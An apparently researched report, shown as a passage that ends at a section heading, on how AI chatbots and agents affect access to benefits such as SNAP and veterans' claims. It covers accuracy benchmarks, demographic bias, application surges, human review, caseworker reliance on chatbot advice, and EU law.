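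The SNAP experts concluded that models consistently struggle when an answer depends on local procedures, such as how to replace a card or reschedule a missed interview. This is plausible, but the published averages give it little support. Models averaged 60.3 percent on questions about benefit cards and 59.9 percent on questions about interviews, both slightly above the overall average. The median was 57.9 percent for states where counties or regions run SNAP, where local practice should vary most, and 59.9 percent for other states. Vals AI suggests that models may have seen more text about the county- and region-run states, since several are large. The experts' conclusion therefore rests mainly on their reading of individual replies.

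More searching didn't necessarily help. Kimi K2.6 ran about 58 searches per question and met 56.6 percent of the criteria, while Claude Opus 4.8 ran 19 and met 68.1 percent. Two models did slightly worse with web search than without it. This could be because the rules weren't online or because some models search badly.

Rules can also be public but rarely discussed. The 2025 law changed both SNAP's work requirements and its immigration rules. Models' scores on questions about exceptions to the work requirements were in the upper half, while their scores on immigrant eligibility were lower. Vals AI suspects that people have written much more about the work requirements, and that models therefore learned more about them. If so, models should have the same problem with other services, because people usually write few articles, guides and forum posts about rules that affect few people.

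Opus 5 scores more than six points higher than the best June model, which suggests that better models alone can improve accuracy. Vals AI argues that they won't because the bottleneck is data, and this is partly right, since no model can look up a rule that exists only in an internal memo. An agent on Sari's phone depends on what the agency publishes, though the agency can give its own agent access to those memos.

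### Does it matter how someone writes?

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested whether two earlier models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, answer differently when people give them the same facts in very different language.

The researchers started with 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots, from a dataset that also records each person's gender, ethnicity, age and other characteristics. They added a new question to the end of each conversation, as though the same person had asked it. Some of these questions gave all the facts relevant to a US government benefit and asked whether the user was eligible. Because the wording of the question never changed, any systematic difference in the answers between groups had to come from the earlier conversation.

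Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they were eligible than to tell men, although the rules did not depend on gender. The answers also varied with age, religion and region of birth across the study's five subject areas, which included medical and legal questions.

The effects on eligibility answers were small on average. Kearney and colleagues measured the probability that the model would answer yes, and judging by their coefficients, the gender differences were no more than a couple of percentage points. A shift of that size changes the answer only when the probability was already close to 50%, which is more likely in unusual cases.

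The title also slightly overstates what the method can establish. Some people may have stated their gender or religion in the earlier conversation, and Kearney and colleagues did not separate those cases from differences in style. Many of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects, so the models may have responded to people's opinions. Applicants would also not usually discuss politics with a chatbot just before asking about food assistance.

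Kearney and colleagues also review other research, which has mixed results. One study found that models recommended harsher sentences for defendants who wrote in African American English, while another found no significant difference between dialects in the universities and places to live that models recommended. Neither study repeats the benefits test, so they don't show whether the gender difference would appear in other models.

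The finding covers two older models and may not apply to current ones. Agencies still have a reason to check for this kind of difference, because it isn't visible in a single conversation.

### Asking a second model

Someone who doubts one chatbot's answer might ask another, but how much that helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each gets a yes-or-no question wrong one time in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong only one time in 25, so agreement is reassuring. If they always fail on the same questions, both will be wrong one time in five, and asking the second chatbot doesn't help.

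In its June study, Vals AI compared the three best and three worst models across seven phases of a SNAP case, from first enquiries to fraud investigations. It found that the weak models had trouble in the same phases as the strong ones, but did worse in them. An agency could use this to predict which phases any model will need help with.

This is weaker evidence against second opinions than it may seem. Outside the six-question fraud phase, average phase scores ranged only from 56 to 61 percent, so the models' profiles had little room to differ. Two models can also score equally badly in a phase but miss different questions, or give different wrong answers to the same question.

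*Confidently Wrong* found that consulting a second model would correct some errors but not others. In March, Opus 4.6 answered its seven failed spacecraft scenarios ten more times each and was wrong all 70 times. Asking GPT-5.4 would have corrected every one of them. But in a later set of 20 harder insurance scenarios, Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on its default setting all wrongly approved the same claim. Their answers accounted for the extra cover that large projects get, but not for an earlier condition that blocked the claim before that cover could apply. GPT-5.4 got the claim right when set to reason before answering.

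When one of the two models that Kearney and colleagues tested treated a group differently on medical or political questions, the other usually showed a similar shift for that group. On legal questions, the two models' shifts tended to go in opposite directions.

If two models give conflicting answers, at least one of them is wrong, and the person knows to check. Agreement is harder to interpret, because the models may both be right or may have relied on the same outdated web page.

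Two models may also agree because they received the same incomplete question. If Sari asks both whether asylum seekers qualify for SNAP, both can correctly say no, which will make her more certain that applying is pointless. She would learn more by telling either model who lives with her, how she earns her money and which state she is in, and then asking what other information is needed.

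## Do AI agents lower burdens, move them or add new ones?

After getting a correct answer, Sari still has to fill in the form, prove what she earns and deal with whatever the agency asks next. An AI agent could do much of that work, but it could also create new work for her. Agencies may also change their demands once many applicants have agents.

### What an agent could take over

The GOV.UK AI Studio, a British government team, uses each part of Halling and Bækgaard's model of administrative burden as a prompt for ideas about agents. In *Using administrative burden to assess new feature ideas*, Webb says the team might ask how an agent could reduce someone's loss of autonomy or tell people about a service they have never heard of. Webb hopes that agents will eventually handle all three costs of administrative burden and make access more equal.

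Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, match specific burdens to abilities that agents have or are acquiring. The table lists some of these matches. Its last column is an inference about where Sari could still get stuck.

| Burden | What an agent could do | Where Sari could still get stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Learning: not knowing whether one qualifies | Compare personal facts with the rules | It may not know about her nephew |
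| Compliance: filling in forms | Write the answers | The first-name box has no true answer |
| Compliance: assembling documents | Find, format and attach them | Her documents disagree with each other |
| Compliance: meeting deadlines | Track them and send replies | A wrong reply goes out in her name |
| Psychological: explaining the case again and again | Keep the full history | The agency's staff may not read it |
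| Psychological: not knowing what happens next | Check for updates and alert her | The agency may post none |

The case for agents is strong because human help works, as the Pennsylvania trial showed, but is scarce. An agent can offer some of the same help at any hour, in dozens of languages, at a small fraction of the cost. If it worked even half as well as human help, many more eligible people would receive benefits. People have already started to use chatbots this way. Schmitz and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1 percent of requests to Google's Gemini involve dealing with government.

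### What trials have measured

The best evidence on outcomes comes from Propel, a company whose app shows more than 5 million SNAP households their balance. Each month about 200,000 of its users don't receive a deposit they expected, most often because of a paperwork problem. Someone who panics and reapplies restarts a 30-day clock, when sending a late form or a missing signature might have been enough.

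*Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* describes a chat assistant that the company Propel offered in spring 2025 to SNAP recipients who had lost benefits. The assistant helped about 1,000 people find the likely cause and the right form, website or phone number in their state. Compared with a randomly chosen control group, they got their next deposit sooner and more of them had their benefits restored within the month. Propel calls the gains modest and gives no figures. Its staff also stepped in when the assistant couldn't solve a problem, and a fixed online questionnaire without chat, which Propel tested in California, produced gains too. The trial is encouraging evidence for quick, specific help, but it doesn't show that a language model has to provide it.

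A later pilot suggests how much of this work there is. In May 2026 a former SNAP administrator at Propel phoned seven Colorado households whose deposits hadn't arrived. Propel's *A bridge to restoring benefits* reports that all seven were still eligible and all got their benefits back. One was a disabled grandmother who had posted her renewal on time, but the county never recorded it. An agent that checked her case every few days might have noticed the missing form before the case closed. Another was a homeless man without a permanent address, who learned that his benefits had stopped only when the money failed to appear. (Seven households without a control group can't show what made the difference, and they also received grocery gift cards.)

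An AI agent should reduce burdens more than simpler technology that costs less to run. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Decreasing SNAP denial rates* provides a benchmark from a trial with 33,574 people who applied for SNAP online in late 2023. Some received ordinary text messages, while others received messages with a link to a better tool for uploading documents. The link reduced denials for incomplete information by 1.1 percentage points, or about one fewer denial for every 90 applicants.

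The largest public pilots measured the quality of answers. More than 10,000 people tried GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that uses official British guidance to answer questions. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76 percent in its first tests to 90 percent, and that the assistant answers 88 percent of the questions within its scope. If the accuracy figure covers only the questions the assistant answered, about four in five in-scope questions got an accurate answer.

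Users said that GOV.UK Chat saved them time, and some said it spared them a phone call. The satisfaction figures, 73 percent who found it useful and 64 percent who were satisfied, seem to come from only 45 survey responses. The pilots did not measure whether anyone claimed a benefit as a result. Some users also wanted the assistant to see their own case, which it can't do. Even so, the government made it available in May 2026 in its app, which had 563,000 registered users, as Trendall (2026) reports in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*.

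Caseworkers' tools have produced less certain results on burden. Chen, Esposito and colleagues, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, followed 61 caseworkers in Los Angeles County for 14 weeks. About 65 percent of them used the chatbot, sending 14 prompts each on average, and use declined over time. There were signs that it reduced the caseworkers' own learning and psychological costs, but the sample was too small to be sure. (A separate experiment measured its effect on their accuracy.)

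Nava, the company that built the chatbot, has since piloted an agent that does more of the paperwork. It collects a family's details from several databases and fills in applications for different programmes, and a caseworker checks and submits them. Caseworkers in Riverside County, California, used it with real families, and Nava (2026) presented the pilot's results in August. Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026) had earlier reported positive feedback from caseworkers. This feedback matters because caseworkers know how long the forms take, but families benefit only if more applications succeed or the process demands less of them.

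### Ten rejected applicants

For *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people from a Reddit forum about SNAP, each of whom a SNAP office had rejected at least once. In hour-long Zoom interviews, the participants described their own applications, read a mock rejection letter, questioned a chatbot that the researchers had built from GPT-4o and Indiana's policy manual, and then compared the chatbot with caseworkers.

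Many people find it embarrassing to ask for help with food, and a hostile caseworker makes it worse. Participants expected to feel less watched with a chatbot and freer to ask basic questions. One said, "you can ask questions all day long and it's not gonna care." They also liked the chatbot's plain explanations of the letter and the idea of not waiting an hour on hold.

The same people described burdens that are absent or different with a caseworker. One regularly emailed personal information to caseworkers but would have phoned the office to ask whether it was safe to give the chatbot a case number. Others wanted to know who would see their data. Some feared that software would apply the rules more harshly, and some missed having somebody listen to them. One participant's caseworker had suggested another way to prove a housing cost when there was no lease, the kind of help people with atypical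 circumstances need.

Checking the chatbot's answers also takes work. Some participants would have looked them up on an official website or called the SNAP office, which puts them back in the queue the chatbot was meant to help them avoid. Five of the ten accepted its answers without checking. That saves time when the answer is right, but a person who acts on a wrong one may lose the benefit. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm it would do, outweighs the effort. For someone with a simple case, it often isn't. Sari probably should check, because her question combines several rules and her nephew would lose his food assistance if the chatbot wrongly answered "no".

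Jo and colleagues can show that these burdens exist but not how common or how large they are. Nine of the ten participants had a bachelor's or professional degree, and on average they rated their digital skills at 4 out of 5, so they probably found the chatbot easier to use than most applicants would. They used it briefly, in a research setting, and none of them relied on it for a real application, so they were often describing what they expected to happen. Choosing people who had been rejected before still suited the subject, since they know where the process fails.

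Staff may also take on the work of checking an AI agent's output. *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025), a study of one organisation's call centre, found that workers had to verify the assistant's output by hand because it misheard or misread things, and rewrite text that didn't follow the organisation's procedures. An agency could count callers' shorter waits as a saving and overlook this extra work. If staff are already overloaded, it may make callers wait longer again.

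### When applications surge

When applying becomes easier, more people apply. That is the goal when the extra applicants are entitled to help, but many agencies have little spare capacity. Schmitz and colleagues call it "agentic flooding" when AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests that substantially strains a service.

They used language models to search for examples in 12 countries and a human reviewer to check the results. They kept 84 potential cases out of 2,288 candidate services. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or a reputable outside source that attributed the change to AI. Nine of the cases concerned benefits and social protection. Some German social courts, for instance, blamed AI-generated claims for most of a 55 percent rise in their caseload in 2025, and some of the letters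 ran to more than 4,000 pages.

The evidence that AI caused these surges is suggestive but far from firm. Officials attributed the change to AI in 58 cases, and only outside sources did so in the other 26. Only 25 cases have figures on volume over time, and in some of those the rise began before ChatGPT appeared. Schmitz and colleagues make no causal claim, but they argue that any other explanation would require people in many countries to have made the same mistake independently. That is a fair point, but officials in different countries have read the same news about AI, so their judgements aren't really independent.

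Nearly all the cases also involve something simpler than an agent that applies on someone's behalf. In 87 percent of them, people used a language model to write text and handled the rest of the process themselves. This could be because agents that navigate websites were not yet in wide use, or because nobody can tell whether an agent or a person filled in a form.

How agencies respond to the surge may matter more to applicants than the surge itself. Agencies responded explicitly in just over half the cases. In 21 they introduced their own AI tools, in 13 they made small changes to the service, and in 14 they added friction, meaning anything that makes a request harder to submit. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. Friction appeals to agencies because they can add it within weeks, while rebuilding a service can take years.

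Fees deter people with little money, and compulsory office visits deter people who can't leave work or find transport. Many places forbid fees for welfare applications, so a benefits agency would be more likely to add an identity check or an appointment. Schmitz and colleagues favour digital identity in the most exposed services, because it lets an agency fill in details it already holds and limit how often each person can apply. This would probably work well for most applicants, but it would move Sari's difficulty to the start of the process, because she would have to match a record before she could apply.

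An agency could also respond by giving people less. Schmitz and colleagues point out that many programs are budgeted on the assumption that a good share of eligible people will never claim. If agents help those people claim, legislators may have to find more money, narrow eligibility or reduce payments.

### When both sides automate

American health insurers often require doctors to get approval before a treatment, a process called prior authorisation. As in a benefit claim, one side submits evidence and the other decides whether it is enough. Doctors now use AI to draft justifications, complete forms and write appeals, and insurers use it to sort requests and help judge them.

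Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) is based on a private workshop for senior people from hospitals, insurers, technology firms and government. Several participants described "bot wars", in which automated messages multiply the exchanges over a single request. The institute concludes that AI may save individual organisations money but hasn't lowered costs across the system.

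Each round of a request costs the insurer an estimated $40 to $50 and the doctor's side $20 to $30, or about $70 together. If AI halved that to $35 but turned one round into three, the total would rise to $105. The institute expects AI to help least with the most contentious requests, which cost the most, because they are hard to spot when they come in.

More exchanges can sometimes help people. Patients and doctors appeal only about 12 percent of denials in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US health insurance programme for older people, and 82 percent of those appeals succeed. They presumably appeal their stronger cases, so the success rate would fall if everyone appealed. Still, software that makes appeals easy should help some patients get treatment they would otherwise have given up on.

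It also helps if the two sides share the requirements at the start. In a pilot run by Optum, software showed doctors what was missing before they sent the request. The company reported 68 percent fewer denials for missing information and 88 percent fewer appeals.

It's easy to imagine a similar loop at a benefits office, although the workshop's evidence is testimony, not a count of messages, and a benefits office doesn't have an insurer's financial incentives. The agency's agent finds that Sari's passport and work permit disagree, and asks for proof of her first name, but no such document exists. Her agent sends an explanation within seconds, and the agency's agent replies that it needs a document. The two programs can repeat this all afternoon at almost no cost, but only Sari can go and look for a document.

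People without an agent could lose even more. The Peterson Health Technology Institute warns of a similar problem in medical billing, where AI helps doctors record more complex visits and charge more for them. Some insurers have responded by cutting payments across the board, which may hurt small and rural practices that never bought the software. Similarly, an applicant who fills in a paper form could face an identity check that an agency introduced because of other people's agents.

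### The average applicant and Sari

A fall in the average burden can leave some people worse off. Herd and Moynihan (2023) argue in *Fewer Burdens but Greater Inequality* that something like this has happened in the US safety net over the past 30 years. They partly blame the delivery of benefits through the tax system and private providers, which are harder for poorer people to deal with.

Automation can have the same effect, as Larsson found with Norwegian child benefit. In *Can Computers Automate Welfare?*, Larsson and Haldar (2021) argue that a government that pays benefits automatically has to give up one of three things: precision, the inclusion of everyone, or a policy designed without regard to the available data. An AI agent might loosen this constraint because it can ask a family for facts that the register lacks, but the government would then have to decide whether to believe the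 answers.

Indiana abandoned an automated welfare system built by IBM because it worked so badly. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* finds that one year after automation, SNAP enrolment had fallen by 15 percent. The system discouraged less needy people from joining but pushed needier people out when they had to renew. A measure of average changes would have missed this difference.

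The following illustration uses invented numbers to compare the hours that Sari and her salaried neighbour spend on an application, first without AI agents, and then when both have one and the agency has tightened its identity checks in response to a surge.

| Task | Neighbour before | Neighbour after | Sari before | Sari after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out who qualifies | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
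| Filling in the form | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Gathering proof | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Checking the agent's work | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Sorting out queries and mismatches | 1 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| **Total hours** | **5** | **2** | **12** | **15** |

If 95 applicants in 100 are like the neighbour and five are like Sari, the average falls from 5.35 hours to 2.65. The agency could truthfully announce that it had halved the average burden, although Sari's had risen by a quarter. Hers could reach 69 hours before the average rose above its original level. If people like Sari gave up, an agency that counted only completed applications would record an even lower average of two hours.

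The agent saves Sari four hours on learning the rules and filling in the form, but adds two hours of checking. She comes out ahead as long as mismatches take her no more than five hours, so whether she is worse off depends on how the agency reacts to them, not on the agent itself. If the agency accepted three versions of her name, she could be one of the people who gain most.

To find out which happens, an agency could introduce an agent for randomly chosen applicants, or in some offices before others. It would need to record beforehand who has a mismatched name, irregular pay or a complicated household, and then compare hours spent, repeat document requests, abandoned applications and final decisions for those people separately. Measuring stress and stigma would require a survey. Randomising applicants within an office would show what the agent does, but if the agency tightened its checks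 for everyone, only a comparison between offices or over time could detect that. The trial would also have to be large, because if one in 20 people in a 1,000-person pilot were like Sari, only about 25 of them would have the agent and 25 would not.

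## Does sending unusual cases to a person solve the problem?

A common remedy for an AI agent's mistakes is to let it handle ordinary applications and pass the unusual ones to a human. This keeps most of the savings and seems to put human judgement where it is most useful. But it works only if five conditions hold:

1. The agent recognises that the case is unusual.
2. A person is available to take it.
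3. That person knows more than the agent, or can find out.
4. They have the authority to depart from the agent's answer.
5. They depart from it when it is wrong, and not when it is right.

Suppose the agency's agent flags Sari's case because her name appears in three versions. If the reviewer has 200 other flags to clear that week, Sari waits. If the reviewer sees only the agent's summary and not the passport with its empty given-name field, they have less information than the agent had. If the software rejects any application without a matching first name, understanding the problem doesn't help the reviewer. A caseworker at a nonprofit may also understand the problem but have no authority over the decision.

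### Errors that never reach a reviewer

Developers often have an agent escalate a case to a person when its confidence is low. They might ask the model how sure it is, or ask it the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. This should work for a blurry passport, but it can't catch a confidently wrong answer. An agent would answer Sari's question about asylum seekers confidently, without involving a person. Asking it again might not help, since Claude Opus 4.6 repeated its mistakes on the spacecraft rules every time.

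Escalating more cases doesn't solve the problem. The extra cases are the ones the agent is slightly unsure about. Its most confident errors reach a reviewer last, when the larger caseload leaves less time for each case.

An agency can instead send cases to a person based on the facts of the case, however confident the software is. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has done this with a tool that gathers evidence for disability claims. A 2024 presentation on the website of SOCOM, the US military's special operations command, lists the criteria for using the tool. A claim goes to a member of staff if, for example, VA has already denied the veteran's claim for the same medical condition or the file lacks the service treatment records.

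A list of SNAP cases to send to a person could sensibly include households with a child who is not the applicant's own, but this works only if the agent has that information. Letting anyone ask for a person also helps, although someone who has received a wrong answer stated confidently may see no reason to ask.

### What caseworkers did with good and bad advice

If a case reaches a person, the outcome depends on whether that person can tell a good answer from a bad one. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs in social services* with 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits, who help people apply for SNAP but don't decide their claims.

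Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP in California. The questions were deliberately hard, based on mistakes that official auditors find in SNAP cases, and at least two audit experts verified the correct answer to each question. A random group of 31 caseworkers answered alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The suggestions came from GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, but the researchers chose how many would be wrong, to simulate chatbots that were 53 to 100 percent accurate. Because the results cover this range of accuracy, they remain useful as models improve.

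| Accuracy of the chatbot's suggestions | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

The chatbots' suggestions helped caseworkers, and better chatbots helped more, but the gains levelled off because caseworkers often rejected correct suggestions. Even caseworkers whose chatbot was always right answered only 65 percent of the hard questions correctly. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau" and consider it a bigger problem than wrong suggestions if chatbots keep improving. The result also counts against the idea that adding a person makes a system safer, because caseworkers with a good chatbot scored lower than the chatbot would have scored alone.

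Wrong suggestions did a lot of damage when they appeared. The next table covers the 35 questions for which the researchers had both a right and a wrong suggestion:

| Difficulty for caseworkers | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4 questions) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |

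On the easy questions, many caseworkers who would have been right on their own deferred to the chatbot. Their estimates of its accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They reported following about 70 percent of its suggestions, and agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. It depended mostly on each caseworker's general willingness to agree.

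These figures allow a rough calculation of when a suggestion is worth showing. If the chatbot is right with probability *p*, and caseworkers are right with probability *c* after a correct suggestion and *w* after a wrong one, their expected accuracy is *cp* + *w*(1 − *p*). On hard questions, this beats working alone if the chatbot is right more than about one time in six. On medium questions it has to be right a little over half the time, and on easy ones about four times in five. (The calculation assumes that caseworkers treat a suggestion the same way however good the chatbot is overall, and the figure for easy questions rests on only four of them.)

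This is fairly good news for people with atypical circumstances, because their cases are likely to be among the hard ones, where even a mediocre agent helps a caseworker. The greater danger is that the agent will mislead caseworkers on points they already know. A caseworker who knows that SNAP doesn't require a court order might still ask Sari for one because the agent did.

Four of the 45 questions come closest to testing atypical circumstances, because their answers depend on a combination of facts about the client. For example, an older client on certain benefits can deduct the cost of travelling to medical appointments, but a younger adult without a disability can't. Caseworkers did worse on these four questions than on the others, with or without a chatbot. Their accuracy did not change when a client's age or gender was changed in a way that made no difference to the rule.

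In the experiment, Gosciak and colleagues asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, which reviewers can normally do, and the typical question took under 40 seconds. The results are therefore weak evidence about reviewers who have time to read the manual or phone the client. The researchers also chose the most plausible wrong suggestions they had, which may overstate the harm in practice. But they chose the most helpful correct suggestions too, and spared caseworkers the work of writing prompts, which may overstate the benefit. They measured answers to test questions, not whether any client received food assistance.

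Still, the figures give a rough idea of how many errors can slip through. If an agent makes 100 errors and flags half of them, reviewers who see its answers would correct about nine of the 100, assuming they do as well as these caseworkers did after a wrong suggestion. If the agent passed on the facts without its answer, they would correct about 19. So an agent that escalates a case because it has low confidence in its answer should perhaps withhold that answer, at least until the reviewer has formed a view.

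### When nobody can look up the right answer

Most SNAP questions have a correct answer. Homelessness services, by contrast, have to decide who gets housing first, because there isn't enough for everyone who needs it. American communities generally try to put the most vulnerable households first, using points from a questionnaire, but caseworkers can depart from the score.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, examined whether language models would set the same priorities. They first gave eight models ten pairs of household profiles from St. Louis and asked which household in each pair should get longer-term housing with support. The models' choices differed considerably. When given only household facts such as income and disability, most models didn't consistently favour either the household at greater risk of becoming homeless again or the one at lower risk. Members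 of the public had shown the same inconsistency in an earlier experiment.

The researchers then had two models each rank real households twice from the same questionnaire data: 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. The correlation between a model's two rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, so a household near the top of one list could easily be far down the other. The rankings also had almost no relationship to the two official scores, with correlations between −0.20 and 0.22. Unanswered questions sometimes influenced a household's position, which is worrying in a system for people whose records have gaps.

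To keep the data private, Pokharel and colleagues produced the rankings on their own computers, using only small models with seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Current models are far stronger, so their rankings may well be more stable.

The official scores are not a reliable standard either. Critics say they are biased and oversimplify people's needs. Among families and young people, the scores barely predicted who received intensive housing support, which may be partly because a suitable home has to be free at the right moment. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that caseworkers sometimes chose less vulnerable households that stood to gain more from intensive help.

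A reviewer who disagrees with a model's ranking needs to understand what the service is trying to achieve and the household's situation, and needs permission to act on that knowledge, because a manual can't settle the matter. The same difficulty could arise at a benefits office that lets a model decide which flagged cases its few reviewers see first. Sari might have a fair reviewer but still have a place in the queue that changes each time the software runs.

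### Human review of veterans' claims

VA uses human review on a large scale. It paid more than $195 billion in disability compensation in fiscal year 2025, according to GAO. It uses automation in two quite different ways.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has an Automated Decision Support tool that searches a veteran's file and federal records and puts the key evidence on a summary sheet. A staff member then decides the claim. The War Horse, a news outlet that covers the military, reports that VA has extended the tool to more than 170 diagnostic codes.

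A separate system handles claims from the families of veterans whose deaths were connected to their service. It extracts data from documents such as death certificates and applies fixed rules. It can automatically approve a claim that meets all the rules, and it sends every other claim to staff. This arrangement is sensible for people with unusual cases because only a person can refuse their claims, though they may wait longer than everyone else.

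The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) estimates that at least 8,000 of about 8,100 automated decisions by the second system, or the letters explaining them, had a legal or procedural fault. But many of these faults were omissions, such as an incomplete summary of the evidence, and the available evidence supported approval in most cases. At least 2 percent of the decisions led to improper payments, which totaled at least $2.7 million.

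VA's own quality check on these claims was too narrow to catch some of the faults. It mainly tested whether the software had extracted the data correctly and followed its rules, while the check on staff decisions also tested whether the overall decision was appropriate. Robodebt would probably have passed the narrower check, because its software did what its designers intended.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) found that the evidence tool's summaries missed relevant evidence, which is a more serious problem for anyone relying on human review. Fox News reported that more than a quarter of the 60 high blood pressure claims in the review were decided wrongly, even though staff had the final say. The sample was small and covered one condition at an early stage of the project. VA has since changed the tool, and the inspector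 general accepted its progress in December 2025.

Staff can easily miss this kind of error because a summary doesn't show what it leaves out. The only sure way to find a document the summary omitted is to search the file, which may run to thousands of pages, and the tool was meant to make that search unnecessary. Jason Anderson, who used the tool as a claims rater until 2025, told The War Horse that it was "really hit or miss" and that he often had to find what it had missed.

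Across disability claims in general, VA staff decided about 94 percent of individual medical issues correctly in spring 2026, but only 84 percent of whole claims, up from around 79 percent in 2024. The two spring 2026 figures are compatible, since a claim with three issues, each with a 94 percent chance of being decided correctly, has about an 83 percent chance of being entirely correct (0.94³).

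NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that improvement. An official in the inspector general's office said that its auditors find more errors than VA does because VA uses a limited checklist. VA's denial rate also rose from 35 percent in fiscal year 2024 to 39 percent in late 2025, but this doesn't prove that VA made more mistakes, since the mix of claims may have changed.

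NOTUS also describes conditions that make careful review difficult. VA has lost 2,400 claims processors since January 2025, and staff who miss production targets can lose their jobs. Derek Debus, a lawyer for veterans, said this encourages some staff to think, "AI said it's good, I'll just click approve." VA replies that it has cut the backlog of old claims from more than 400,000 to about 70,000 and that accuracy has gone up.

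In *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, Hogan (2026) reported in November that VA employees say an automated tool for speeding up reviews makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. Their accounts fit the 2023 audit and Anderson's experience. The claim that errors are soaring is harder to reconcile with VA's published rates, but it could still be true, since the inspector general has doubts about those rates. Even accurate rates for all claims couldn't separate the tool's effect from the effects of quotas and lost staff.

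### A right to be an exception

If human review fails this easily, one response is to put more of the responsibility on whoever relies on the automated answer. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, argue that high average accuracy does not justify applying a rule to a particular person. They say that before harming someone based on such a rule, a decision-maker should take reasonable care to establish that the person is not an exception. They also say the decision-maker should take more care when the possible harm is greater.

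They propose three factors for judging whether the decision-maker has done enough:

- **Harm** is what the person stands to lose if the decision goes against them.
- **Individualisation** is how much relevant information about this person the rule takes into account.
- **Uncertainty** is how unsure the prediction remains, whether from missing information or because nobody could know the outcome yet.

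Adding information doesn't always reduce uncertainty. Cen and Raghavan give the example of a medical program that bases its predictions on similar past patients. The more precisely it describes a patient, the fewer similar patients it can find. A program that compared Sari with past applicants would have the same problem.

The right is also different from a right to have mistakes corrected. A court that chose a prison sentence by coin toss would wrong the defendant even if the sentence happened to be correct. A decision-maker can also take proper care and still be mistaken, so people can't claim the right simply because they dislike a decision. Cen and Raghavan suggest that a person would first show that the decision-maker had neglected one of the factors. The decision-maker could answer that doing better would have taken excessive resources or harmed others, and the person could reply with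 a workable alternative.

The idea needs some adjustment for benefits because Cen and Raghavan wrote about systems that make predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay, while SNAP eligibility depends mostly on written rules. Sari can't become eligible by being an exception to the immigration rule. But an agent that treats her mismatched documents as a sign of fraud is making a prediction, and the right would then help her by requiring the agency to investigate before refusing her nephew.

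The main objection is that officials can use discretion unequally. Someone has to decide who counts as an exception, and the Danish schools showed how officials can use that freedom against people with certain names. Articulate applicants may also be better at presenting themselves as special cases. The same problem arises in criminal law, Cen and Raghavan's own example, where American legislatures introduced mandatory minimum sentences partly to make sentencing fairer and more consistent.

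That history also shows the limits of removing discretion. Mandatory sentences moved much of the power from judges to prosecutors, who choose the charges and explain their choices less openly. Some juries refused to convict murderers when the death sentence was automatic. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that courts must consider the individual and the circumstances of the offence before imposing a death sentence.

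The risk of unequal treatment is therefore a better reason to supervise exceptions than to abolish them. An agency could require reviewers to record why they departed from the agent's answer, and compare how often they do so for different groups. It could also give reviewers more freedom to accept an unusual document than to demand an extra one. Neither measure guarantees equal treatment, but both make unequal treatment easier to detect than in an agent's unexplained answers.

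### What EU law requires

EU law already requires human review in some cases. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the law allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) describes the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions and opposed a European Commission proposal to change that. A draft compromise among member states dropped the proposal, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

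The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, and override them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The original Act gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply for high-risk systems already on the market, according to the law firm Kennedys in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, which predates the amendment.

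Article 22 covers only decisions that software makes alone. An agency that has an employee approve every output can argue that the article doesn't apply, even if the employee barely checks the outputs. If an agent's answer discourages someone from applying, the agency can also argue that it made no decision.

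## How can rare circumstances be found and sampled?

Human review and a right to contest a decision do little for someone whose problem nobody has noticed. An agency can look for such problems in advance by testing its agent on prepared cases. But a test only exposes failures in the circumstances it covers, and most rare circumstances won't be included by chance.

### What a random sample leaves out

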